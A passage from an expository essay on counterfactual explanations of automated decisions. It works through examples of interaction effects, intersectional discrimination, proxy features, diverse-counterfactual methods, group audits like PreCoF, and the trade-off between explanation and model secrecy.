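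In Model B, sex and working hours interact. A woman on €35,000 is refused the loan if she works part-time, but working part-time makes no difference for a man on the same income. This is the kind of harmful combination the UK guidance refers to, and nothing in the woman's letter indicates it.

### Two points where the calculation needs four

The table shows what each model decides at an income of €35,000, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

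| Applicant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, part-time | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, full-time | 0 | 1 |
| Man, part-time | 0 | 1 |
| Man, full-time | 0 | 1 |

Write f(1,1) for the decision about a woman who works part-time, f(1,0) for a woman who works full-time, and f(0,1) and f(0,0) for the corresponding men. In Model B, working part-time changes the decision for women by f(1,1) − f(1,0) = 0 − 1 = −1. For men it changes the decision by f(0,1) − f(0,0) = 1 − 1 = 0. The interaction is the difference between these two differences:

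f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

This sum is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 for Model B and 0 for Model A. According to *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*, epidemiologists call it the interaction contrast and use it to study how two risk factors combine.

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, give a geometric version. The four combinations are the corners of a rectangle, and the model's output for each is the height of a point above that corner. A flat sheet can pass through all four points only if the contrast is zero. A flat sheet can pass through any three of them, so the fourth usually determines whether there is an interaction.

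A counterfactual explanation gives the model's output at only two points, the original case and the changed case. In the woman's letter, the changed case has a different income, so only the original case is a corner of this rectangle. The decisions at the other three corners remain unknown. There are eight possible combinations of those decisions, and five of them involve an interaction.

If Model B's lender had instead told her "You would have got the loan if you worked full-time", she could have ruled out Model A, for which that statement is false. But the statement is also true of a Model C that requires €40,000 from all part-time workers, men included, and €30,000 from everyone else, with no interaction between sex and hours. If the lender also told her that she would have got the loan as a man, she would know the decision at three of the four corners. The contrast would then have to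 be −1 or −2, so she would know that sex and hours interact. Three corners are enough here only because the decision must be 0 or 1. With a score that can take any value, she would need the fourth.

The contrast also depends on income. At €25,000 both models refuse everyone, and at €45,000 both approve everyone, so the contrast is zero and someone who checks only those incomes will miss the interaction. Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026), in *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, calculate the contrast for many pairs of cases instead of relying on one comparison. They average its absolute value so that opposite effects do not cancel out.

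A counterfactual that changes both features at once doesn't help much either, because it leaves out the two cases where only one feature changes. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) points out that methods for generating counterfactuals usually don't measure how much each change or their interactions contributed. The total change in the output is the sum of each change's effect by itself and the interaction. To separate them, the provider has to run the model on the two missing cases.

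### What achievable advice leaves out

When a lender limits the search to features that applicants can change, sex and race drop out of every explanation. In the earlier example of a deduction for ethnicity, this hid one feature. Here it also hides the interaction. The contrast for Model B requires the decisions about two men, but a search that holds sex fixed only covers cases where the applicant is a woman. The lender can tell her that full-time work would have got her the loan, but no number of explanations of her own case will show her that men are not penalized for part-time work.

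She might reasonably conclude that the lender distrusts part-time workers in general, as in Model C. A full-time job would get her the loan, so the advice is sound for someone planning to reapply, but it gives her no reason to complain about sex discrimination. Barocas and colleagues find this kind of concealment particularly worrying because the American statute that requires lenders to give reasons is itself an anti-discrimination law.

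Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) argue in *Fair and Adequate Explanations* that counterfactual explanations allow this kind of concealment because they are partial. In their example, a bank tells a woman earning €50,000 that she would have got a loan if she had earned €100,000. This can be true even if a man earning €50,000 would have got the loan.

They propose that a fair explanation must expose every prejudicial factor that affected the person, even if a simpler explanation would answer her question. The lender using Model B would then have to tell the woman that a man with her income and hours would have got the loan. Under their definition, a prejudicial factor can combine several features, so it can include discrimination against a group such as black women. But someone still has to decide which combinations to check.

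### When only a joint change flips the decision

In Model B, changing the woman's sex is enough to flip the decision. Huang and Grote describe a harder case, in which a rejected job applicant would still not have got an interview if she had been a white woman or a man of her own race, but would have got one if she had been a white man. Testing race and sex separately would therefore have cleared the employer. They argue that the result of changing both together is sufficient grounds for her to demand a review.

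A search for the fewest changes would also tend to miss the counterfactual that changes both race and sex, even if it were allowed to change them. Any single change that works, such as another year of experience, would rank higher.

To rule out this kind of discrimination, someone has to test every combination of attributes. With k yes/no attributes there are 2ᵏ combinations, including the applicant's own, so up to 2ᵏ − 1 tests are needed. That is 3 tests for two attributes, 7 for three and 1,023 for ten. Attributes with more than two values require more tests. For example, five ethnic groups, two sexes and three age bands make 30 combinations, or 29 tests.

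Huang and Grote worry about the burden of providing so many explanations. The employer's computer can easily run an ordinary model on tabular data 1,023 times. That number is a much greater obstacle for an applicant who can make only a few queries or has to read all the results.

An applicant can take a shortcut if moving an attribute to its favoured value can never hurt her. She can switch all the attributes to their favoured values at once, and if the decision stays the same, no smaller combination would have flipped it. But she has to know which value the model favours, and that value may differ between people. A model could favour women among older applicants and men among younger ones.

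A joint flip can occur even when the model has no special rule for the combination. Suppose the bank from the earlier sections keeps its formula but subtracts 0.06 from every woman's score and another 0.06 from every black applicant's score. A black woman with an income of €37,500 and two years in her job would score 0.75 + 0.10 − 0.30 = 0.55 before the deductions and 0.43 after them, which is below the threshold of 0.5. A white woman or a black man with the same record would score 0.49 and also fail, while a white man would score 0.55 and pass.

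For the decisions, the contrast is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, which looks like an interaction. For the scores, it is 0.43 − 0.49 − 0.49 + 0.55 = 0, because the two deductions add up. The apparent interaction comes from applying the threshold to the scores.

*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* describes a similar dependence on scale in medicine. Suppose 10% of patients recover with neither of two drugs, 20% with either drug alone and 40% with both. If we add effects, the drugs interact, because the contrast is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.1, which is not zero. They do not interact if we multiply effects, because each drug doubles the recovery rate whether or not the patient takes the other.

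The refused woman has the same complaint whichever scale we use. But an engineer trying to fix the model needs to know whether it makes two general deductions or applies a rule aimed at black women, because the repairs are different. *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (2020) notes that a model which only adds up separate effects cannot represent an effect specific to a combination of race and sex. The bank's model only adds up separate effects, yet it still produces Huang and Grote's pattern. Joint tests would therefore still be needed if lenders were required to use simple additive models.

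Statistics about whole groups can also miss joint discrimination. Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from black women, black men, white women and white men, and approves 80% of the black men and white women but only 40% of the black women and white men. The approval rate is 60% for women, men, black applicants and white applicants, so checking one attribute at a time reveals no disparity. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) credits the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw with showing how anti-discrimination law failed black women by treating race and sex separately.

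### Groups that the model never records

All these tests assume that the model has an input for race or sex. Many lenders leave such features out, and other features can then stand in for them. Huang and Grote give the example of ZIP codes, which can indicate race in segregated areas.

An interaction between two features can be a much more precise proxy for a trait such as ethnicity than either feature alone. Suppose a lender has 400 applicants, with 100 in each combination of northern or southern postcode and part-time or full-time work. Ninety of the northern part-timers belong to an ethnic minority, as do 10 applicants in each of the other three groups. The minority makes up half of all northern applicants and half of all part-timers, but 90% of northern part-timers. If a model requires a higher income only from northern part-timers, the stricter rule applies to 75% of minority applicants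 and less than 4% of everyone else.

The lender could truthfully tell one of them that she would have got the loan with a southern postcode, or with a full-time job, and neither explanation would mention ethnicity. Even the full four-point calculation would show only that postcode and hours interact. An auditor needs to know who lives in the north and works part-time to recognise the harm, and that information is outside the model. Asher and colleagues allow for this by counting a group as a possible prejudicial factor if some combination of recorded features picks out its members.

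Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, use a causal model to supply some of the missing information. In one example, a bank that considers only salary and account balance refuses a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. Under their causal model of how sex affects both figures, she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852 as a man. They then compare how the bank treats people like her with how it treats people like this male counterpart. An ordinary counterfactual explanation could not mention her sex, because sex is not an input to the bank's model.

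They also tested race and sex together on the records of 21,790 law school applicants, about 1,830 of them non-white women. They simulated an admissions rule that used only college grades and entrance test scores. Among the non-white women, they found 5 cases of discrimination when they tested race and sex separately and required each to change the decision by itself, and 113 when they changed both together.

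The gap is less striking than it looks because the separate tests counted a woman only if changing her race alone and changing her sex alone each changed her result. In a related test, Alvarez and Ruggieri compared each woman with 15 similar applicants and did the same for her counterpart. Among the women whom only the joint test had flagged, sex alone made little difference: the rule refused 96% of the comparable women and 94% of the comparable men. Race alone made a large difference, with refusal rates of 93% and 23%. Many of these women would therefore have had a case on race alone. The result is good evidence against requiring proof on each attribute separately, but weak evidence that the combination had its own effect. It also depends on the causal model, which Alvarez and Ruggieri describe as an agreed view of the problem, not the only correct one.

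### What one flip can prove

These limits do not weaken an explanation that names a protected feature. If changing only a woman's sex would have got her the loan, the decision depended on her sex. Huang and Grote consider this especially powerful evidence for a person contesting a decision. They would let her use it even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision. To trigger a review, she needs to show only a serious possibility of error, not prove that the lender must overturn the decision.

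If changing one woman's gender in the data changes the model's decision, that is evidence about her case, not proof that the model treats women worse as a group. Her complaint can stand even if women as a group get good results. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) suggests that counterfactual explanations could have revealed discrimination in hiring if gender, or keywords associated with women, had kept appearing in them. Finding such a pattern requires many explanations and a search that can return those features.

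Even a counterfactual that changes the applicant's sex does not show how sex interacts with other features. "You would have got the loan if you had been a man" is true under Model B, but it would also be true if the lender required €40,000 from all women. An auditor who takes the statement to mean that the model penalizes women in general might test full-time workers, find that the model treats men and women alike, and dismiss the complaint as an isolated error.

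### Silent, misleading or an obstacle

The UK guidance's objection could mean that counterfactual explanations give no information about interactions, mislead people about them, or make them harder to find. The comparison of Models A and B fully supports the first reading, at least for the explanation about income. That explanation is true of both models, one with the interaction and one without, so nobody can tell from it which one the lender uses.

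Whether the explanation misleads depends on how the recipient interprets it. The letter does not say that everyone needs an income of €40,000, and the woman would be wrong to infer it. She is more likely to make this mistake if the lender presents income as the reason for the refusal, or doesn't tell her that the search left out features she cannot change. Barocas and colleagues warn of a false sense of control, which is a plausible risk, but they give no experiment that measures how often it arises.

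Interactions can also mislead someone who only wants to reapply. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model in which more debt counts against applicants with low incomes but in favour of those with higher incomes. Someone who is told to earn more might also pay off her debts, expecting this to help, and be rejected when the raise alone would have got her approved. The explanation would still be true, since it assumed that her debts stayed the same.

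The claim that these explanations make interactions harder to find has the least support. Any test that was possible before a true letter was sent is still possible afterward. The four-point calculation needs only inputs and outputs, so it also works with the model closed. Tsang and colleagues use it to search for interacting pairs around a single case, and the number of runs grows with the square of the number of features. For 20 features there are 190 pairs, and checking each pair twice, once with the other features at the person's own values and once with them at neutral reference values, takes about 420 runs. A lender or regulator could easily run this search, though it can miss interactions that appear only when some of the other features are at the person's values and the rest are at reference values.

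Li and colleagues applied the same calculation to neural networks without interpreting their internal weights. One test used an artificial formula with ten features, only two of which interact. In an ordinary network trained on it, that pair accounted for 31% of the total measured interaction, compared with 60.7% in a network designed to multiply features. The other 69% in the ordinary network was spread over 44 pairs, so most of those interactions were probably small. Still, the network had learned interactions that were not in the formula, and the researchers could detect them from its outputs.

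Relying on explanations instead of testing the model can make interactions harder to find. Model B's lender could send the same letter to every part-time woman earning between €30,000 and €40,000, and anyone who checked the letters would find each one true. An auditor who thought to test each combination of sex and working hours at an income of €35,000 would need only four runs to find the rule.

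## Whether giving many counterfactuals repairs the limits

The woman whom Model B refused could not have discovered its stricter rule for part-time women from one letter about income, but two more answers, one about sex and one about hours, would have revealed it. Defenders of counterfactual explanations can therefore say that the fault lies in how providers use them. At present a provider picks one changed case by its own measure and sends it. If the recipient got several answers, or asked the questions herself, the provider's choice would matter less, and she might learn a lot by combining answers that each reveal little. Providers could keep using complex models without publishing them. How well this works depends on whether the answers are for someone who wants to reapply, someone who disputes the refusal, or an auditor.

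### Several options for someone who will reapply

A provider that sends two explanations has to make sure they aren't near copies. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built DiCE, which several of the comparisons above include, for this purpose. For each pair of changed cases, DiCE computes a similarity

k = 1 / (1 + distance between the two cases)

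which is 1 for identical cases and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. It puts the similarities in a square grid and takes the grid's determinant, a number that is 0 if two of the cases are identical and close to 1 if they all lie far apart. With only two cases, the grid has 1 in two opposite corners and k in the other two, so the determinant is 1 − k².

DiCE then looks for the set with the lowest total: a penalty for missing the desired decision, plus half the average distance from the original case, minus the determinant. The table applies this to the bank's applicant, using the distance from the worked example. All the changes would get her the loan, so the total leaves out the penalty.

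| Pair of options | Distance apart | Determinant | Average distance from her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 more, or €6,000 more | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| €5,000 more, or two more years | 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.75 | −0.47 |
| €5,000 more, or €20,000 more | 1.5 | 0.84 | 1.25 | −0.22 |
| €5,000 more, or ten more years | 5.5 | 0.98 | 2.75 | 0.40 |

The formula picks the second pair, which is the sensible one. The determinant alone would not have picked it, because it measures only how far apart the options are, not whether they require different kinds of change. It gives a higher score to ten more years, and it scores "€5,000 or €20,000" as highly as "€5,000 or two years", although the first of these offers her no real alternative to finding more money.

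Mothilal and colleagues asked for up to ten explanations for each of 500 cases per dataset. Nearly all of DiCE's explanations were valid and distinct, while the simpler methods never found more than six for any person in the reoffending data. But DiCE's more varied explanations called for larger changes on average. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) still uses the same kind of determinant.

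These tests had no human participants. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, asked online participants to act as careers counsellors for students whom a company had turned down for a paid internship. Each student's CV showed zero to five stars for each of four skills, and a hidden linear model decided who got in. The participant read an explanation of the refusal and chose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters. Each course added a star. The plan had to get the student accepted quickly, because the students were struggling to pay their rent and might have to drop out. A successful plan earned the participant a bonus of 10 cents if it took one semester, 5 cents for two and 1 cent for three.

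The explanation was either a counterfactual, showing the nearest CV that would have succeeded, or a ranked list of the three most important skills, much like the principal reasons that US lenders already send. The model had no information about the timetable. In some tasks, the timetable allowed a participant who followed the explanation to finish in two semesters. In others, following the explanation took three semesters, although different courses would have worked in two. One further experiment compared the ranked list with a bar chart of the skills' importance, and another compared it with two counterfactuals side by side. Each experiment had about 100 participants, who saw both kinds of explanation.

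| Experiment | Explanation | Successful plans | Semesters, suitable timetable | Semesters, unsuitable timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | Ranked list | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | Bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Ranked list | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Ranked list | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

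A single counterfactual did not lead to significantly more successful plans than the list, and it led to much slower plans when the timetable was unsuitable. Most participants copied the counterfactual. With the list, they more often skipped a skill whose course came too late and made up for it elsewhere. Two counterfactuals raised the success rate, and also saved time when one of them fitted the timetable (2.13 semesters against 2.34). When neither fitted, participants still followed one of them.

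The average times include only successful plans, so they have to be weighed together with the success rates. If the success rates for unsuitable timetables matched the overall ones, the ranked list would have got roughly 46 out of 100 students accepted within two semesters and left 28 with a second refusal, compared with about 4 and 12 for the two counterfactuals. Students would therefore want the list if they faced eviction and the counterfactuals if they could wait.

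The experiment puts counterfactuals at a disadvantage because, for the unsuitable timetables, the researchers deliberately chose two that both took three semesters. In the first experiment, seven sets of courses would have got each student accepted, and with an unsuitable timetable only one of them could be finished in two semesters. A provider that picked two of the seven at random would include the two-semester set 29% of the time, and one that sent all seven would always include it. The hidden model adds up weighted skills, so their order of importance is the same for every student, which also favours the ranked list. In the fraud example, where features interact, the feature with the largest weight had no effect on the decision.

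Upadhyay and colleagues accept that their data were artificial and that the participants had not been refused anything themselves. They argue that the failure should be worse in practice, because real applicants have more circumstances that a model doesn't record. They conclude that researchers should look beyond counterfactual explanations and, if they still use them, should offer several.

Neither remedy lets the counsellor ask whether her own two-semester plan would work. The bank's applicant could also use such a question, to learn before resigning that a new job at €35,000 would not be enough. Nobody in these experiments could ask about a plan of their own, so the value of doing so is untested. The tool GAM Coach lets people state preferences and revise their options. Its users liked it, but Upadhyay and colleagues point out that its study measured mainly opinions. Opinions are weak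 evidence here, since 74% of participants in the first experiment preferred the counterfactual to the list.

### Questions from someone who disputes the decision

A varied set of nearby options is less useful to a person who thinks the decision was wrong. "You would have got the job with a PhD" may be true and still give her no grounds for complaint. Huang and Grote therefore want recipients to choose the questions. Each person could test a limited number of changed cases on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the field and some statistics. Rules fixed in advance stop a provider from choosing an explanation after seeing the results, but they leave someone other than the recipient to decide what she is told.

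The main example is Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. The useful counterfactual is that he would have got an interview if he had not scored badly on the test. To make his case, he also has to show that his illness lowered his score and that it doesn't affect his work, which he could support with reports from earlier jobs. Another applicant with the same score and the same counterfactual might have no such reports. The employer can't know which explanation will help which applicant, because the deciding facts are not in its data.

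Behm might not have known either. He knew his diagnosis, but he may not have known that it mattered to the test. Huang and Grote compare him to a patient with a headache who can't say which of her habits is relevant until a doctor asks. For this reason they add the case worker, an idea from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. They also suggest that providers publish a short summary of which features the model relies on most. A person could then ask about her most likely suspicions first, or spread her questions over different kinds of features.

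Asking about specific changes works well for someone who already has a suspicion. The woman whom Model B refused needs only two questions, and a single question that changes both race and sex would expose the employer who would have interviewed only a white man. But 20 features make 190 possible pairs to change, and someone with ten questions and no suspicion will probably miss the pair that matters.

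Huang and Grote describe two kinds of mistake for which even well-chosen questions work poorly. In one, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her recorded debt is too high relative to her income. The debt figure may be out of date, mistyped or calculated with the wrong formula. She would notice the error if an explanation gave the debt ratio she needed and she knew hers was already lower. But nothing directs the search for counterfactuals towards the incorrect entry. They think the bank should instead show her the record, let her correct it and run the application again.

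Reading the whole record is clearly better for a mortgage form with a dozen entries, because the applicant can catch every error she is able to recognise. The advantage is less clear for the file with tens of thousands of entries that worried Wachter and colleagues, where a few questions could narrow the search. She needs access to the record either way, since learning that the bank would have approved her with a lower debt ratio doesn't tell her what ratio it has on file.

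The other mistake is to apply a pattern that holds for most people to someone it doesn't fit. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the model's pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. If the model is right for 95% of people, he has to argue that he is among the other 5%.

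The counterfactual helps him by showing which pattern to challenge. But he can see that the pattern is wrong for him only if he has asked about his diet and knows about vegan diets, anaemia and thalassaemia. If the model has no entry for thalassaemia, none of his questions to it can bring up the disorder. A doctor who read his notes might see the problem at once. He therefore needs the hospital to provide a person who can overrule the model, and more counterfactuals cannot replace that person.

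### Patterns across many people

An auditor can ask far more questions than an applicant, and about everyone. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, do this to find out how a model disadvantages a group. They begin by counting the people whose unfavourable prediction would flip if only their sex, race or origin changed. Then they remove that feature, train the model again, and change every other feature of every refused person, one feature at a time. Numbers take ten typical values and categories take up to ten common ones. For each feature, they calculate

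share of refused women for whom changing it is enough − share of refused men for whom it is enough

and flag the feature with the largest difference.

In one small example, a model predicts that pupils will fail if they attend School 2 or have a low IQ. It predicts that four girls will fail, all at School 2 with a high IQ, so a change of school would reverse all four predictions. It also predicts that three boys will fail, but a change of school would reverse the prediction for only one of them. The difference between the girls' and boys' shares is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, the largest such difference in the example. If one girl is told that she would have passed at the other school, she can't tell from this that the school rule mostly affects girls.

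They applied the method to random forests trained on five datasets. The gaps in the table are the differences, in percentage points, between the groups' shares of favourable predictions. The last column is for a model trained without either the group feature or the flagged feature.

| Data | Predictions that flip when only the group changes | Feature flagged | Gap, full model | Gap, both features removed |
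|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 13 women, 1 man | Marital status | 17.0 | 16.8 |
| Young offenders in Catalonia | 7 foreigners, no locals | National group | 17.5 | 1.0 |
| Crime in US communities | None | Children of unmarried parents | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| School grades | 3 boys, no girls | School attended | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| US law students | 45 non-white, 3 white | Entrance test score | 15.9 | 7.5 |

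The grades show why pooling is useful. Girls had higher average grades than boys (12.25 against 11.41), yet the model predicted good grades for fewer of them. Removing gender from the data widened this gap in predictions from 4.3 to 11.5 points. More girls attended the school with lower grades, and without gender the model could no longer adjust for girls' better results. In the individual predictions, gender had directly counted only against boys.

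The flagged feature is not always the one to remove. Dropping marital status from the census model hardly changed the gap, probably because the data still recorded which people were husbands. Goethals and colleagues say they want to start a discussion about whether a feature is justified, not to settle it. They also warn that the groups must be large, which is why they left out the German Credit data.

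Because the method tries every feature itself, the provider cannot select the results. Many letters chosen by the provider would not be a substitute. But trying one feature at a time has a serious drawback. The third boy in the small example attends School 2 and has a low IQ. Changing either one alone still leaves him with a fail, so he counts towards neither feature.

With real groups, this can reverse the result. Take the 400 applicants from the earlier postcode example, where ethnic-minority applicants make up 90 of the 100 northern part-timers and 10 of the 100 people in each other group. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who lives in the north or works part-time. It refuses 110 of the 120 minority applicants (92%) and 190 of the other 280 (68%). A southern postcode alone would get 90 of those 190 accepted (47%), but only 10 of the 110 refused minority applicants (9%), because most of the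 others both live in the north and work part-time. The figures for working hours are the same. PreCoF would give both features a score of −38 points, suggesting that they mainly held back the majority, although together they cause the whole disparity.

Goethals and colleagues saw signs of this in the law school data, where nearly every feature except the test score appeared more often in explanations for white students, because non-white students were further from a favourable prediction and more often needed several changes. They suggest extending the method to changes of two or more features. With 20 features and ten values each, testing pairs would raise the number of runs per person from 200 to about 19,000, which is still feasible for many tabular models.

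Other audits avoid the problem by looking for changes that work for a whole group. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes FACTS, which takes an action, such as a set of new feature values, and compares how many people in each subgroup it would help and how difficult it would be for them. In the example, changing to a southern postcode and full-time work would help every refused applicant, and the minority would more often need both changes. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) instead matches people of similar merit across groups and checks whether their explanations agree.

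### What enough answers give away

Giving more counterfactuals adds several burdens, of which computing is the smallest. Case workers need salaries and training. Applicants have to read the explanations they receive, and the evidence that people benefit from several comes from an experiment with two, whereas one Lending Club applicant had fifteen. Huang and Grote add that people who are already well off can more easily use what they learn to game a model, which could widen existing inequalities. They leave open how large a burden is tolerable.

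Providers probably object most to the loss of secrecy, a concern Barocas and colleagues raised. Two counterfactuals were enough to recover the bank's formula, and even one can be. If the bank measures distance in a straight line, with income in units of €10,000 and employment in units of two years, the nearest changed case has €4,000 more income and 0.4 more years in the job. On that scale, the shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so anyone who knows the units and that the model is linear can draw the boundary from this one counterfactual. A larger model takes more counterfactuals to recover, but their number alone is a poor guide to how much they reveal.

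Mothilal and colleagues tested how well a model's decisions can be predicted from a few counterfactuals. They took the original case and at most ten of DiCE's changed cases, and predicted that each other person would get the same decision as the case they most resembled. For people close to the original case, these predictions were about as accurate as those from LIME, which fits a simple model to 5,000 samples. The researchers treated the result as a sign of how well a person could guess the model's behaviour from the explanations, but a competitor could use the same explanations to guess it just as well.

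Answers can also expose other customers. Some methods return a real approved applicant as the changed case, which reveals part of that person's record. *Exploiting explanations for model extraction via knowledge distillation* proposes private counterfactuals as a defence against copying the model. But Huang and Grote note that such protections work only if the number of questions is limited, and a limit might rule out the question a person needed. A limit per person is also easy to get around. A hundred applicants with ten questions each can pool 1,000 answers, and so can a competitor that recruits them. The bank cannot easily stop the competitor without also stopping applicants who want to compare how it treated them.

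Whether the model stays opaque depends on what the questions are meant to establish. The answers don't disclose its internal workings, but a complete list of its decisions would show everything it does. For 20 yes/no features, that list has 1,048,576 entries. The two answers that would reveal Model B's rule fill in only two entries. An explanation can therefore expose a harmful interaction that someone already suspects while leaving nearly everything else about the model undisclosed.

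Showing that no such interaction exists anywhere is much harder. Unless the model belongs to a family that rules some patterns out, any blank entry could be the one where a particular combination of features counts against someone. A bank that filled in enough of the list to reassure its applicants would effectively have published its model. It could give the same access to a regulator bound by confidentiality, but that regulator would have little use for explanations designed to keep the model secret.
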